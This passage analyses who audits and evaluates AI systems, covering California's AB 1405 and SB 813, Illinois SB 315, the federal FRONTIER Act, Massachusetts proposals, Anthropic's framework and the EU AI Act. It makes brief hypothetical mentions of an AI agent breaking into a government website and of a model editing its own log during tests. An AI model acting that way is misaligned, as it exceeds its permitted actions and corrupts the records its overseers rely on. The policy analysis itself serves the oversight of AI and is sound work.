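Fabiano proposes a separate profession of AI legal specialists. They would have advanced legal training but would not necessarily be admitted to practise. They would know all the digital laws that can apply to an AI system, and enough about machine learning to talk to engineers directly. Fabiano bases the proposal on the claim that only legal reasoning can establish with authority what a legal duty means. In Fabiano's view, technologists who have studied law are useful, but they answer a different question from what the duty means.

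Fabiano denies that this ranks law above other disciplines. But the specialists would shape strategy and policy while other people did the technical work, and their interpretation would come before the compliance officer's procedures. In Abbott's terms, this is a claim to diagnosis that leaves much of the treatment to others.

Fabiano is right about the gap in the data-protection officer's mandate, and the IAPP's finding about poor understanding of AI gives some support to the complaint that people have taken on the work uncritically. The case for a new profession is weaker, because Fabiano has no data showing that organisations without such a specialist do worse. Someone has to interpret a legal duty, but a privacy lawyer could do that with a product-safety lawyer and an engineer.

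Lawyers also soon need technical help to apply the law. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A lawyer can explain what a court would probably consider in deciding what is appropriate, but someone who knows the technology has to say whether a tool's errors are avoidable and what it would take to avoid them. If the legal answer depends mostly on those facts, the engineer is doing part of the interpretation.

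The profession is also difficult to assess because its full list of competences is secret. Fabiano deposited the list with a registry in May 2025 and, to prevent incomplete copies, has kept it private until a suitable institution can present it. This prevents law schools from teaching from the list and critics from testing it.

Fabiano says an employer might measure the specialist's work by, for example, how many policies they write, how many contracts they revise and what share of staff receive training. A few of the measures are closer to results, such as the number of bias cases the organisation finds and corrects. But a company could do well on most of them while its AI continued to harm people.

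### How a procedure becomes compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, studied how activity of this sort comes to count as obeying the law. Her main case, in *Working Law* (2016), was discrimination in American workplaces. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned it but did not specify what employers had to do to comply, so personnel managers and lawyers recommended written policies, complaint procedures and equal-opportunity offices.

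As more employers adopted these measures, people came to expect them of any responsible employer. Lawyers cited them in court, and judges increasingly treated having them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the organisations a law regulates determine much of what it means. Power criticised auditing on similar grounds, but Edelman's theory also includes the courts, which can accept an empty procedure as a legal defence.

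In a 2011 article, Edelman and colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such procedures. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that an employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure.

Lawyers and personnel managers became more important in the process, without having to prove that any procedure reduced discrimination. They may also have gained from fear of lawsuits. In a 1992 article, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger found that the two professions' journals had greatly exaggerated the threat of being sued for wrongful dismissal.

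The way companies are responding to AI laws looks similar to the early steps in Edelman's cases, though those were not about AI safety. AI laws require measures that are "reasonable" or "appropriate", and companies respond with policies, committees and impact assessments. By spring 2024, 39% of the organisations in the IAPP's survey had an AI governance committee. The IAPP also says companies commonly add questions about AI to their existing privacy forms. If a court later accepts a completed form as evidence of care, whoever designed the form, possibly a lawyer who has never tested a model, will have helped to decide what the law requires. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has applied Edelman's theory to privacy law, arguing that paperwork there often takes the place of real protection.

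Judges may defer less readily to company procedures in cases about AI. Edelman and colleagues found deference most likely when the people suing had little power and the judge had to rule on something that nobody could observe directly. An AI agent that breaks into a government website leaves visible evidence, and a completed form would be a poor defence. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants without anyone noticing is much closer to the cases Edelman studied. Procedures can also help, since a company can't check its AI tools until it has listed them.

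### Control, advice or liability?

Lawyers fully control only the legal part of the work, such as interpreting duties, drafting contracts and answering regulators or people who sue. That part is larger at a company that buys AI, because the buyer can refuse the product, restrict its use or negotiate better terms, but usually can't retrain the model or study its internals. Where the general counsel also supervises the governance staff, lawyers come close to controlling all AI governance, but the surveys suggest that only a minority of companies are organised this way.

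At frontier developers, lawyers mostly advise, but their advice is harder to ignore than that of ethics staff, who often got changes made only when the law might require them. The former OpenAI employee's account of legal staff screening research papers suggests that lawyers can also affect what outsiders learn. Lawyers don't judge whether a model is dangerous, and the frameworks don't give them that role.

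A lawyer who helps a company break the law can lose the right to practise, which gives lawyers some independence from their employer. AI engineers face no such sanction, though some people have proposed licensing them. But a company lawyer's client is still the company, so a danger that creates no liability may be of little professional interest to its lawyers, even if it worries the people who test its models.

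Lawyers could gain the most influence after something goes wrong. In the United States, a court usually cannot force a company to reveal what it told its lawyers to get legal advice. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that companies often have outside lawyers hire and direct the technical investigators after a data breach. Some lawyers told the investigators not to write a final report, in case it helped the other side in court, so security staff had less to learn from.

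If companies treat AI incidents the same way, lawyers will direct the people who can find out why a model misbehaved. Abbott would call that subordination, and the lawyers would not need to understand the model. Laws that require companies to report incidents would limit the secrecy, because privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers but not the underlying facts.

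## How did accountants gain special treatment in California's AI audit law?

Accountants in California now have a rule made specially for them, whereas lawyers in AI safety work benefit from legal privilege, which was not written with AI in mind. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which from 2029 bars anyone who has not registered with the state from selling certain audits of AI systems. Accountants must register too, but they can follow their own profession's rules instead of much of what the law requires of other auditors. The first version of the bill, from February 2025, had no provisions about accountants.

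### A register open to anybody

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's original bill applied only when another state law required an independent audit of an AI system. Before doing such an audit, the auditor would have to enrol with California's Government Operations Agency, pay a fee, and submit a short description of the business and its procedures. The bill did not itself require audits or prescribe how to do them. The public could look up auditors on the agency's website and report misconduct. Auditors needed no exam, degree or licence, and could list whatever qualifications they wished.

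Nobody had registered opposition when the committee considered the bill in April 2025, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had written to express concern that AI auditing lacked resources, comprehensive standards and rules for auditors' conduct. The committee's staff replied that New York City's hiring law had already produced a number of AI auditing firms, and that individuals could get certificates from bodies such as the Institute of Internal Auditors. They also cited a KPMG survey in which 91% of business leaders thought regular audits were the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. KPMG is one of the world's four largest accountancy firms, so it had an interest in that answer. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee, so one would expect its analysis to be friendly.

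By August, a coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the coalition called it premature and said it would impose mandatory audits before there were standards or qualified auditors. The bill did not require any audits, though a register would make it easier for legislators to require them later. The coalition's complaint that the bill lacked meaningful professional requirements was better founded.

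The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses and disciplines the state's accountants, raised different concerns. It warned that the bill "will likely create inconsistencies in who can perform the audits", how auditors did them and what they cost. It also expected oversight to overlap, because an accountant who audited an AI system might answer to both the Board and the Government Operations Agency. As a regulator, the Board had reasons to object beyond protecting the profession's market. The committee did not report any remedy proposed by the Board, but an obvious way to avoid the overlap was to have the Board alone oversee accountants.

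In a letter opposing AB 1405, four business groups, including the Chamber, described the auditors they would accept. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the letter at length. The groups wanted "independent, standards-based and standards-bound professionals" who would have certificates to prove their expertise, face legal consequences for misconduct, keep companies' secrets, and work to standards clear enough for courts and shareholders to rely on. The quoted passage does not name accountants, but it fits them much better than it fits the algorithm auditors and model evaluators.

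AB 1405 then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where expensive bills wait for a decision, and was still there on 1 July 2026. The Government Operations Agency had estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That cost alone could explain the delay, and the committee papers do not show how much the objections contributed.

### "We already have one"

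In early 2026 CalCPA, the professional society for California's accountants, gave legislators a briefing called *Building Trust in Emerging Systems*. It dealt with AI and with sustainability reporting, where companies publish figures such as their greenhouse-gas emissions. CalCPA said California did not need a new model of trust for either subject because "we already have one". It was referring to the accountants' system of licences, ethics rules, professional standards and state oversight, which it called "plug-and-play".

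The society asked legislators to build on this system and not to weaken confidence by allowing providers without comparable independence, standards and oversight. It cited SB 253, California's climate disclosure law, as a precedent. Accountants were already working with the state's Air Resources Board on how to check companies' reports under that law.

The climate precedent supports only part of CalCPA's case. Accounting's rules against auditing a company you own shares in, and its procedures for disciplining dishonest auditors, can be applied to emissions and AI with little change. The criteria for a good result are harder to transfer, because an emissions report contains quantities that an accountant can recalculate and AI safety has few of those. CalCPA acknowledged that standards for AI were still developing and advised legislators to take their time. A slow timetable would also have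 suited the many accountancy firms that were still exploring the business.

### A seat on a commission that never met

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began with a bolder plan. Under an early version, recorded in the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn the certificate from any that fell short. If somebody sued a developer over injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have given companies a strong reason to hire the certifiers.

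McNerney later replaced this scheme with a state commission that would designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside assessors of AI risk. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this kind of private verification, was the bill's sponsor (the outside group championing it). By 16 June 2026, the planned commission had seven seats: two for AI businesses, one for academic AI safety research, one for civil society, one for organisations that represent workers, one for the Attorney General and one for the president of the Board of Accountancy. The bill reserved no seat for safety engineers or security professionals.

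The commission was to write minimum standards to test whether an AI system met California law, and advanced standards to test whether it did substantially better than the law required. IVOs, which the committee's staff called "super-auditors", would specialise in the advanced standards. The commission could consult licensed accountants for advice, and the bill listed them separately from other AI auditors and ahead of them.

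On 1 July the Assembly committee published amendments that McNerney had accepted. One replaced the Board's president with a practising accountant, appointed by the governor, "who represents the accounting and auditing profession". This mattered because the president represents a regulator that is supposed to protect the public. Other amendments added professional accountancy bodies to the sources of standards the commission had to consider, and required it to align its work with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable. The minimum standard would now concern the "operational effectiveness" of an AI system and the "design and implementation of internal controls", which is very similar to the wording accountants use when they report on a company's controls.

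The Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 unless McNerney amended it. It argued that no seven people could know enough to judge AI standards in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, while established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists. The committee's staff suggested that working groups could supply the missing expertise. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill outright, partly because other states were planning similar schemes with different rules.

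The legislature kept the working groups but dropped the commission, along with the accountants' seat on it. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the commission's job to the Government Operations Agency, whose working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts". The text no longer names accountants among the people the agency should consult, although they can still be included as AI auditors. It keeps the instruction to align with existing audit and assurance standards.

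SB 813 became less favourable to accountants during the summer and more favourable to machine-learning engineers. The law does not define an AI safety expert. An alignment researcher, a safety engineer and an ethicist could each claim the title, and the agency will have to choose among them when it sends out invitations.

### The two laws as signed

AB 1405 changed much more before it was signed. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which gives the signed text and summaries of earlier versions, shows that one late amendment turned the enrolment scheme into a compulsory register and added the provisions on accountants. From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering.

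The definition of a covered audit had also changed. In 2025 it meant any state-mandated independent audit of an AI system. It now means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs in order to comply with state law. The new definition includes voluntary audits but focuses on controls. If state law required managers at the hypothetical company to sign a form before each update, checking those forms would be a covered audit. Giving the model impossible tasks to see whether it edits its own log probably would not be, though a lawyer could argue that the log is a control.

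Registering should be fairly easy. An auditor submits contact details, any certificates, a list of the California laws it audits against, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. The state must announce on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules of conduct are more demanding, but weaker in one respect than the 2025 version. Auditors may not check their own work or audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. People may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, which would cover job talks like those Bak-Coleman criticised at METR if the assessment counted as a covered audit. The 2025 text also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The signed law has no waiting period, so someone could apply to the company as soon as the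 audit ends.

Accountants get different treatment on some of these points:

| Subject | Other registered auditors | Licensed accountants who follow their professional standards |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, fees and keeping records for ten years | Required | Required |
| Contents of the audit report | A list in the law, including the audit's limitations and any gaps in access | The law treats the list as satisfied if the report covers the required subject matter |
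| Independence, objectivity and competence | A list in the law, plus any standards the agency adds | State accountancy law, and the ethics code and attestation standards of the AICPA, the accountants' national body |
| Complaints | The Government Operations Agency may investigate | The agency notifies the Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back |

There is a sensible case for this, because accountants already work under detailed independence rules and a second set might contradict them. The special treatment also deals with the overlap the Board had warned about. The Board can take away an accountant's licence, a heavier penalty than removal from an AI register.

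The treatment of competence is harder to defend. AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the knowledge and skills for the job, including any specialised expertise, and to follow any further professional standards the agency adopts. An accountant who complies with the AICPA's code automatically satisfies both requirements. If the agency later required AI auditors to train in testing language models, accountants would apparently be exempt unless their profession adopted a similar rule. The AICPA's code does require competence, so accountants who took on work they did not understand would be breaking it, but their profession would have more say than the agency over how much they needed to understand.

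Complaints raise a similar problem, because the Board's investigators know how to recognise a bad financial audit but may need outside help to recognise a bad audit of an AI system. It is also unclear whether the agency could remove an accountant from the AI register if the Board took no action. A violation is grounds for removing any registered auditor, but the law sets out a separate process for complaints about accountants.

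SB 813 requires the agency to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. These organisations must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the measurements and methods for doing so. They also need enough technical staff and independence from the company they assess. The company may pay them market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result.

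The scheme is voluntary for developers, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* acknowledges. The legal reward for hiring an IVO has shrunk from a presumption that the developer took reasonable care to a statement that an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", but these apply to the auditors, and neither law requires an AI company to have an audit.

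### A mild form of closure

AB 1405 is a mild form of what sociologists call closure, since anyone who accepts the rules and pays the fee can register. It does not screen applicants for competence, which a medical licence is meant to do. Legislators may make it stricter, because adding an exam to an existing register is easier than creating a licensed profession from scratch.

Accountants gained a favoured route into the work, but far less than what Abbott calls full jurisdiction. CalCPA had asked legislators to avoid providers without comparable standards and oversight, but AB 1405 lets those providers register. Once registered, algorithm auditors such as BABL AI can sell the same audits as an accountancy firm. Accountants have the practical advantage of using rules and reports they already know, and they keep their own regulator.

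Accountants may have gained another advantage by accident. The 2025 bill required all AI auditors to keep clients' information confidential, but the signed law dropped that requirement. Accountants' professional code still requires confidentiality, so a company worried about its secrets has a reason to prefer them. Competitors could promise confidentiality in a contract, but they would not risk losing a licence if they broke it.

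The two laws also suggest a division of labour. AB 1405 covers audits of controls, which suit accountants, and SB 813 covers assessments of risk, which suit evaluators. But neither law reserves its task for a particular group. An accountancy firm could hire specialists and apply to become an IVO, much as the AICPA proposed to use specialists on its audit teams, and an evaluation organisation could register as an auditor.

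The division is also unclear in the text of SB 813, which defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits of controls. Yet under the bill, an IVO can register without auditing compliance with state law. The agency may have to clarify this before evaluators can be sure which set of rules applies to them.

### Did lobbying produce the exemption?

The order of events makes lobbying a plausible explanation. The Board of Accountancy complained about overlapping oversight in 2025, CalCPA promoted the profession's existing rules in early 2026, and the signed law relies on those rules and leaves complaints to the Board. The Assembly committee's paper of 1 July 2026 still described the compulsory register as something Bauer-Kahan planned to add, so the provisions on accountants probably entered the bill in the last two months before she sent it to the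 governor.

None of these documents shows who asked for or wrote the provisions. CalCPA's briefing does not mention AB 1405 or SB 813. The Assembly committee's list of organisations with a registered position on SB 813 includes no accountancy body, although the algorithm-auditing company Eticas appears as a supporter. The same paper credits one amendment to the advocacy organisation Encode, which wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commission's members, but attributes the amendments about accountants only to "further stakeholder feedback".

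Other explanations fit the same facts. Legislative staff might have wanted to avoid having two regulators for one profession, as the Board had suggested, or to reduce the agency's costs by sending some complaints to a body that already employed investigators. Bauer-Kahan might have wanted to satisfy business groups that had demanded "standards-bound professionals", since accountants were the easiest such professionals to find. All of these motives could have been present at once. Drafts of the amendment and correspondence between legislators' offices and the accountants would help to settle the question.

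The business groups' role is just as uncertain. The final version of SB 813 omits the commission that the Chamber had criticised and requires the working groups that the committee's staff had suggested. The legislature may have been responding to the Chamber, or it may have wanted a cheaper scheme.

### Evaluators inside companies

Two weeks after signing the laws, Newsom named a group of expert advisers. According to Khari Johnson, they were to recommend whether California should require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Newsom also ordered state agencies to speed up work on AB 1405 and SB 813. The Government Operations Agency can open the register early, but the ban on unregistered auditors cannot begin before 2029 unless the legislature changes the date.

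The group's four members were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The governor's office does not describe any of them as an accountant, auditor or evaluator. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting them and the state's emergency services office, and Newsom released it on 18 November.

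Under the main proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These proposals would make a voluntary scheme compulsory. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

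The governor's list calls for "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" but does not specify whether the overseers should work inside the companies. Oversight would be difficult without a similar arrangement, because a model in training normally sits on the developer's private computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, describes what embedding could involve. Evaluators would get employee-like access, which the AI Evaluator Forum's letter also requested. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and have a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. GovAI wants developers to start with three subjects: how they monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

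AB 1405 could cover the evaluators because monitoring and permissions are controls. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If an embedded evaluator checked whether a company had the monitoring it had promised in its framework, the check could well be a covered audit, and the evaluator would then have to register from 2029. An accountancy firm could offer to do the same check under its own professional rules. Testing whether the model was aligned would probably remain outside AB 1405, and the accountants would need to hire somebody who knew how to do it.

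A further problem is that SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay its evaluator. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which the Assembly committee quoted, suggested that governments explore a licence for evaluators and either fund them or arrange a common pool of money, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

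## Whose expertise do other laws and regulators recognise?

California's AB 1405 is unusual in naming a profession. Other lawmakers who want outsiders to check AI developers mostly ask for "expertise" or "competence" and let someone else decide who has it. That may be the developer, a government official or a committee that writes technical standards, and they won't all choose the same people. So for each measure, it helps to ask who may do the assessment, what qualifies them, who decides that they qualify, and what they assess.

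### Illinois and the auditor who hires experts

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the annual audits begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and that the law otherwise largely follows those of California and New York.

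The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence", which must include a record of employing or contracting specialists in frontier-model safety. On a plain reading, the people who run the audit don't have to understand frontier models themselves, provided they have experience of hiring people who do. This is very close to what the AICPA had proposed to the White House, where an accountant would lead the audit and evaluators would join the team as specialists.

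The phrase about standards also sounds like accountancy. American accountants call their rules for auditing financial statements "generally accepted auditing standards". Those rules would be little use for checking an AI developer, and accountants examine other kinds of claim under separate attestation standards. A court could read the phrase more loosely, as whatever standards competent auditors of AI generally accept, but nobody has yet established what those are.

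Technology trade groups used this gap to criticise the law. NetChoice testified that the bill created "an impossible compliance burden" because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, AnIntent reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that no credentialed class of auditors existed, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Chamber of Progress called the audit rules "all liability and no standards", as quoted in Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. These groups have reasons to resist audits, but their description of the profession is accurate. It is weaker as an argument against the law, because people seldom write auditing standards before audits are required, and Illinois has allowed until 2028.

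The audit is also narrower than the trade groups' alarm suggests. The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework, and examines its internal controls, but does not have to assess whether the model is dangerous. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment must not depend on the result. The state does not approve auditors in advance and relies on publicity instead. The auditor's report must name everyone who worked on it and describe their methods, and the developer must publish it with any necessary redactions.

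### The FRONTIER Act separates two jobs

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House. It would create two kinds of outside check, with very different rules about who may do them.

The first is an annual compliance audit, required of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. The bill copies Illinois's competence test word for word, but uses "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" in place of "generally accepted auditing standards". The new wording no longer sounds like a reference to accountants' own professional standards. An accountancy firm could still do the audit, and so could an evaluation organisation that knows how to examine a company's controls.

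The second check is an assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). Only developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI and earned over $5 billion in three years would need one. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would update them, how it would follow up any faults it found, and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Before issuing a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular dangers could advise on granting or revoking licences.

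The bill thus licenses an organisation and its methods, and individual evaluators would not need to pass an exam or join a register. This suits a young field, where a good method matters more than a certificate and may be out of date within a year. One ground for revoking a licence is that technological progress has made the IVO's methods obsolete.

The bill's vocabulary comes partly from accountancy. A "lead assessment partner" or equivalent signs the report, which must disclose any "material weakness", accountants' term for a serious fault in a company's financial controls. But the work is mostly evaluation. An IVO may subcontract specialised parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it, so either an accountancy firm or an evaluator could hold the licence and hire the other. California's SB 813 also left open which profession would be responsible.

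The IVO's task may be too much for either group. An IVO must decide whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an evaluator finds that a model slightly raises the chance of a biological attack, somebody must also estimate how much good the model will do in medicine, education and business, then compare the two. Model evaluators have no special skill in estimating economic benefits, and accountants have no criteria for it. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations made this comparison workable, IVOs would be making political decisions and presenting them as technical ones.

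Requiring independence from the industry could also exclude many of the best-qualified applicants. The large accountancy firms sell services to technology companies, and evaluators have often worked at AI laboratories or hope to. The bill leaves the exact conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write them.

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its own wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. This might persuade cautious organisations to take the work, but it would remove one of the usual penalties for professional negligence. The main sanction would be loss of the licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if models the IVO had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed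 to carry out.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers about third-party audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the targets. AB 1405 might survive because it regulates auditors and doesn't require developers to be audited, but a court could read the bill more broadly. None of this will happen soon, since the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill not passed by then lapses.

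Other legislators are interested in licensed verifiers. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", which would license IVOs federally, and a Virginia law, SB 384, which requires state officials to study whether such licensing would work.

### Massachusetts asks for evaluators as well

The Massachusetts Senate attached AI rules to a $575.4 million economic development bill, which it approved on 24 July, as Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports. The amendment on outside checks, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), requires an annual compliance audit, with the Illinois wording on both standards and competence, and an independent evaluation of the developer's models at least every 120 days.

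In the evaluation, a third party makes its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk and says whether it disagrees with the developer's risk report. It also examines how far the models can automate AI research. It gets access to the developer's most capable models and can question the company. This is work for model evaluators, and the amendment lets a developer hire several, each covering a different risk. A biosecurity group could test whether the models help with weapons, while another organisation tested for loss of control.

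The amendment is less precise about evaluators' qualifications than about auditors'. It applies the Illinois competence test to auditors, but leaves the standards for evaluators to the attorney general, who must write them within a year of the act taking effect. The duty to commission evaluations could start as early as January 2027, so evaluators might finish several rounds of work before anyone has defined who is qualified to do it. Until then, the firmest requirement would be independence. Each third party must certify its independence and its sources of funding in writing to the attorney general.

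The attorney general would also explore a licence for evaluators and could publish ratings of them. A separate clause provides for a study of licensing people to assess AI for harms below the catastrophic level, such as personal injury and property damage. It is one of the few parts of the American proposals that might create new work for algorithm auditors, because catastrophic risk usually means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

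Whether the AI provisions survive depends largely on a few negotiators, because the House version of the bill has none. The two chambers must agree on a final text by 5 January 2027 or the bill dies (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). As of early December, it was still in conference.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports the provision, while OpenAI asked legislators to consider annual audits like those in Illinois and warned of "fragmented oversight". OpenAI's preference would keep the auditors' role but remove the evaluators'. It would also exempt the company from outside tests every four months, so it may not reflect a view on which profession knows more.

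### Anthropic's two proposals

The Massachusetts plan for evaluators closely follows a list from Anthropic (2026), in places word for word. In its June framework, the company recommended that governments publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing, provide or arrange their funding, and help new organisations enter the field. The Massachusetts amendment, dated at most seven weeks later, gives those tasks to the attorney general. Anthropic, which evaluators would assess, thus helped write the first draft of their profession's rules.

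The framework acknowledged that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". It also warned of *evaluator shopping*, in which a developer hires whichever evaluator asks the least of it. To prevent this, an agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. Eventually a government agency might do evaluations itself, either alongside private evaluators or in place of them.

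On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but, unlike the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act, would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft.

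An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". This is defensible on licensing, because the framework only suggested exploring a licence as one of several ways to judge whether an evaluator was qualified. But registration does much less than a licence would. It identifies evaluators to the government without establishing that they are competent, and it would do little to stop a developer from choosing a lenient one.

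Most of the public anger concerned the government's power to stop a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes Anthropic, which has a reputation for safety, as suddenly on the defensive. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, but that alone would not change who may evaluate a model.

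### Would an aviation regulator for AI need safety engineers?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay published with Anthropic's framework, Dario Amodei compares frontier models to cars, drugs and especially aeroplanes. He thinks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, is a good template for AI regulation. A frontier model would undergo technical testing and auditing, as an airliner does, and the government could block or reverse its release if it fell short.

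The FAA relies heavily on safety engineering. Before airlines can fly a new type of airliner, its manufacturer must show that the design meets the agency's rules. Engineers work out which failures could destroy the aircraft and show that each is "extremely improbable", which the FAA's guidance treats as roughly one occurrence in a billion flight hours. As with the strictest level of IEC 61508, testing alone can't demonstrate this, so the engineers also rely on analysis of the design, evidence about components, and records of how they did the work.

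Amodei's actual proposals draw on a different profession, model evaluators, who already do the kind of testing he proposes. A qualified third party would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The safety engineers at York would probably find this testing too narrow, as they did with AI safety cases. A government that took the aviation comparison literally would also want hazard analysis before training, an account of each major design decision, and limits on the conditions of use. Few evaluators are trained in that work, and a frontier model has no detailed design that an engineer could check as they would an aircraft's.

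A stricter reading of the aviation analogy would help safety engineers more than anything now in the American bills, none of which mentions them. Amodei's looser version still has merit, because the FAA can ground an aircraft without proving to a court that it will crash, and comparable authority over models would be useful.

Amodei would let either a government agency or private organisations do the evaluations, with the government authorising and inspecting the private ones. Aviation has long used both. The FAA authorises private engineers, many of whom work for the manufacturer, to approve some designs on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised how much the agency had delegated to Boeing. An evaluator outside the developer would be more independent than an engineer employed by Boeing, but the government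 would still need enough of its own experts to tell when the evaluator was wrong.

### In Europe, product testers and a panel of scientists

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes systems used for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control as "high-risk", and requires a *conformity assessment* before a company sells one. For most of these systems, the developer does the assessment itself. The maker of a recruitment tool therefore needs no independent auditor under the Act, although an employer that uses the tool in New York City may need one.

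A *notified body* is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to check whether products meet EU law. The AI Act requires one to check some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when the developer has not fully applied the relevant technical standards. Notified bodies also check AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. They must be independent and have enough "administrative, technical, legal and scientific personnel" with experience of the relevant AI systems, data and legal requirements.

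This wording mentions work that lawyers do, but it doesn't name a profession. In practice it favours established product-testing and certification companies, because many already serve as notified bodies for medical devices and machinery. Their methods are close to those of safety engineers. An evaluation organisation could also apply, but few have reason to want this work, since much of it would involve quality-management systems and technical files.

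The work will also arrive later than planned, because the EU's legislators agreed in 2026 to delay the rules. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems are now due to apply on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

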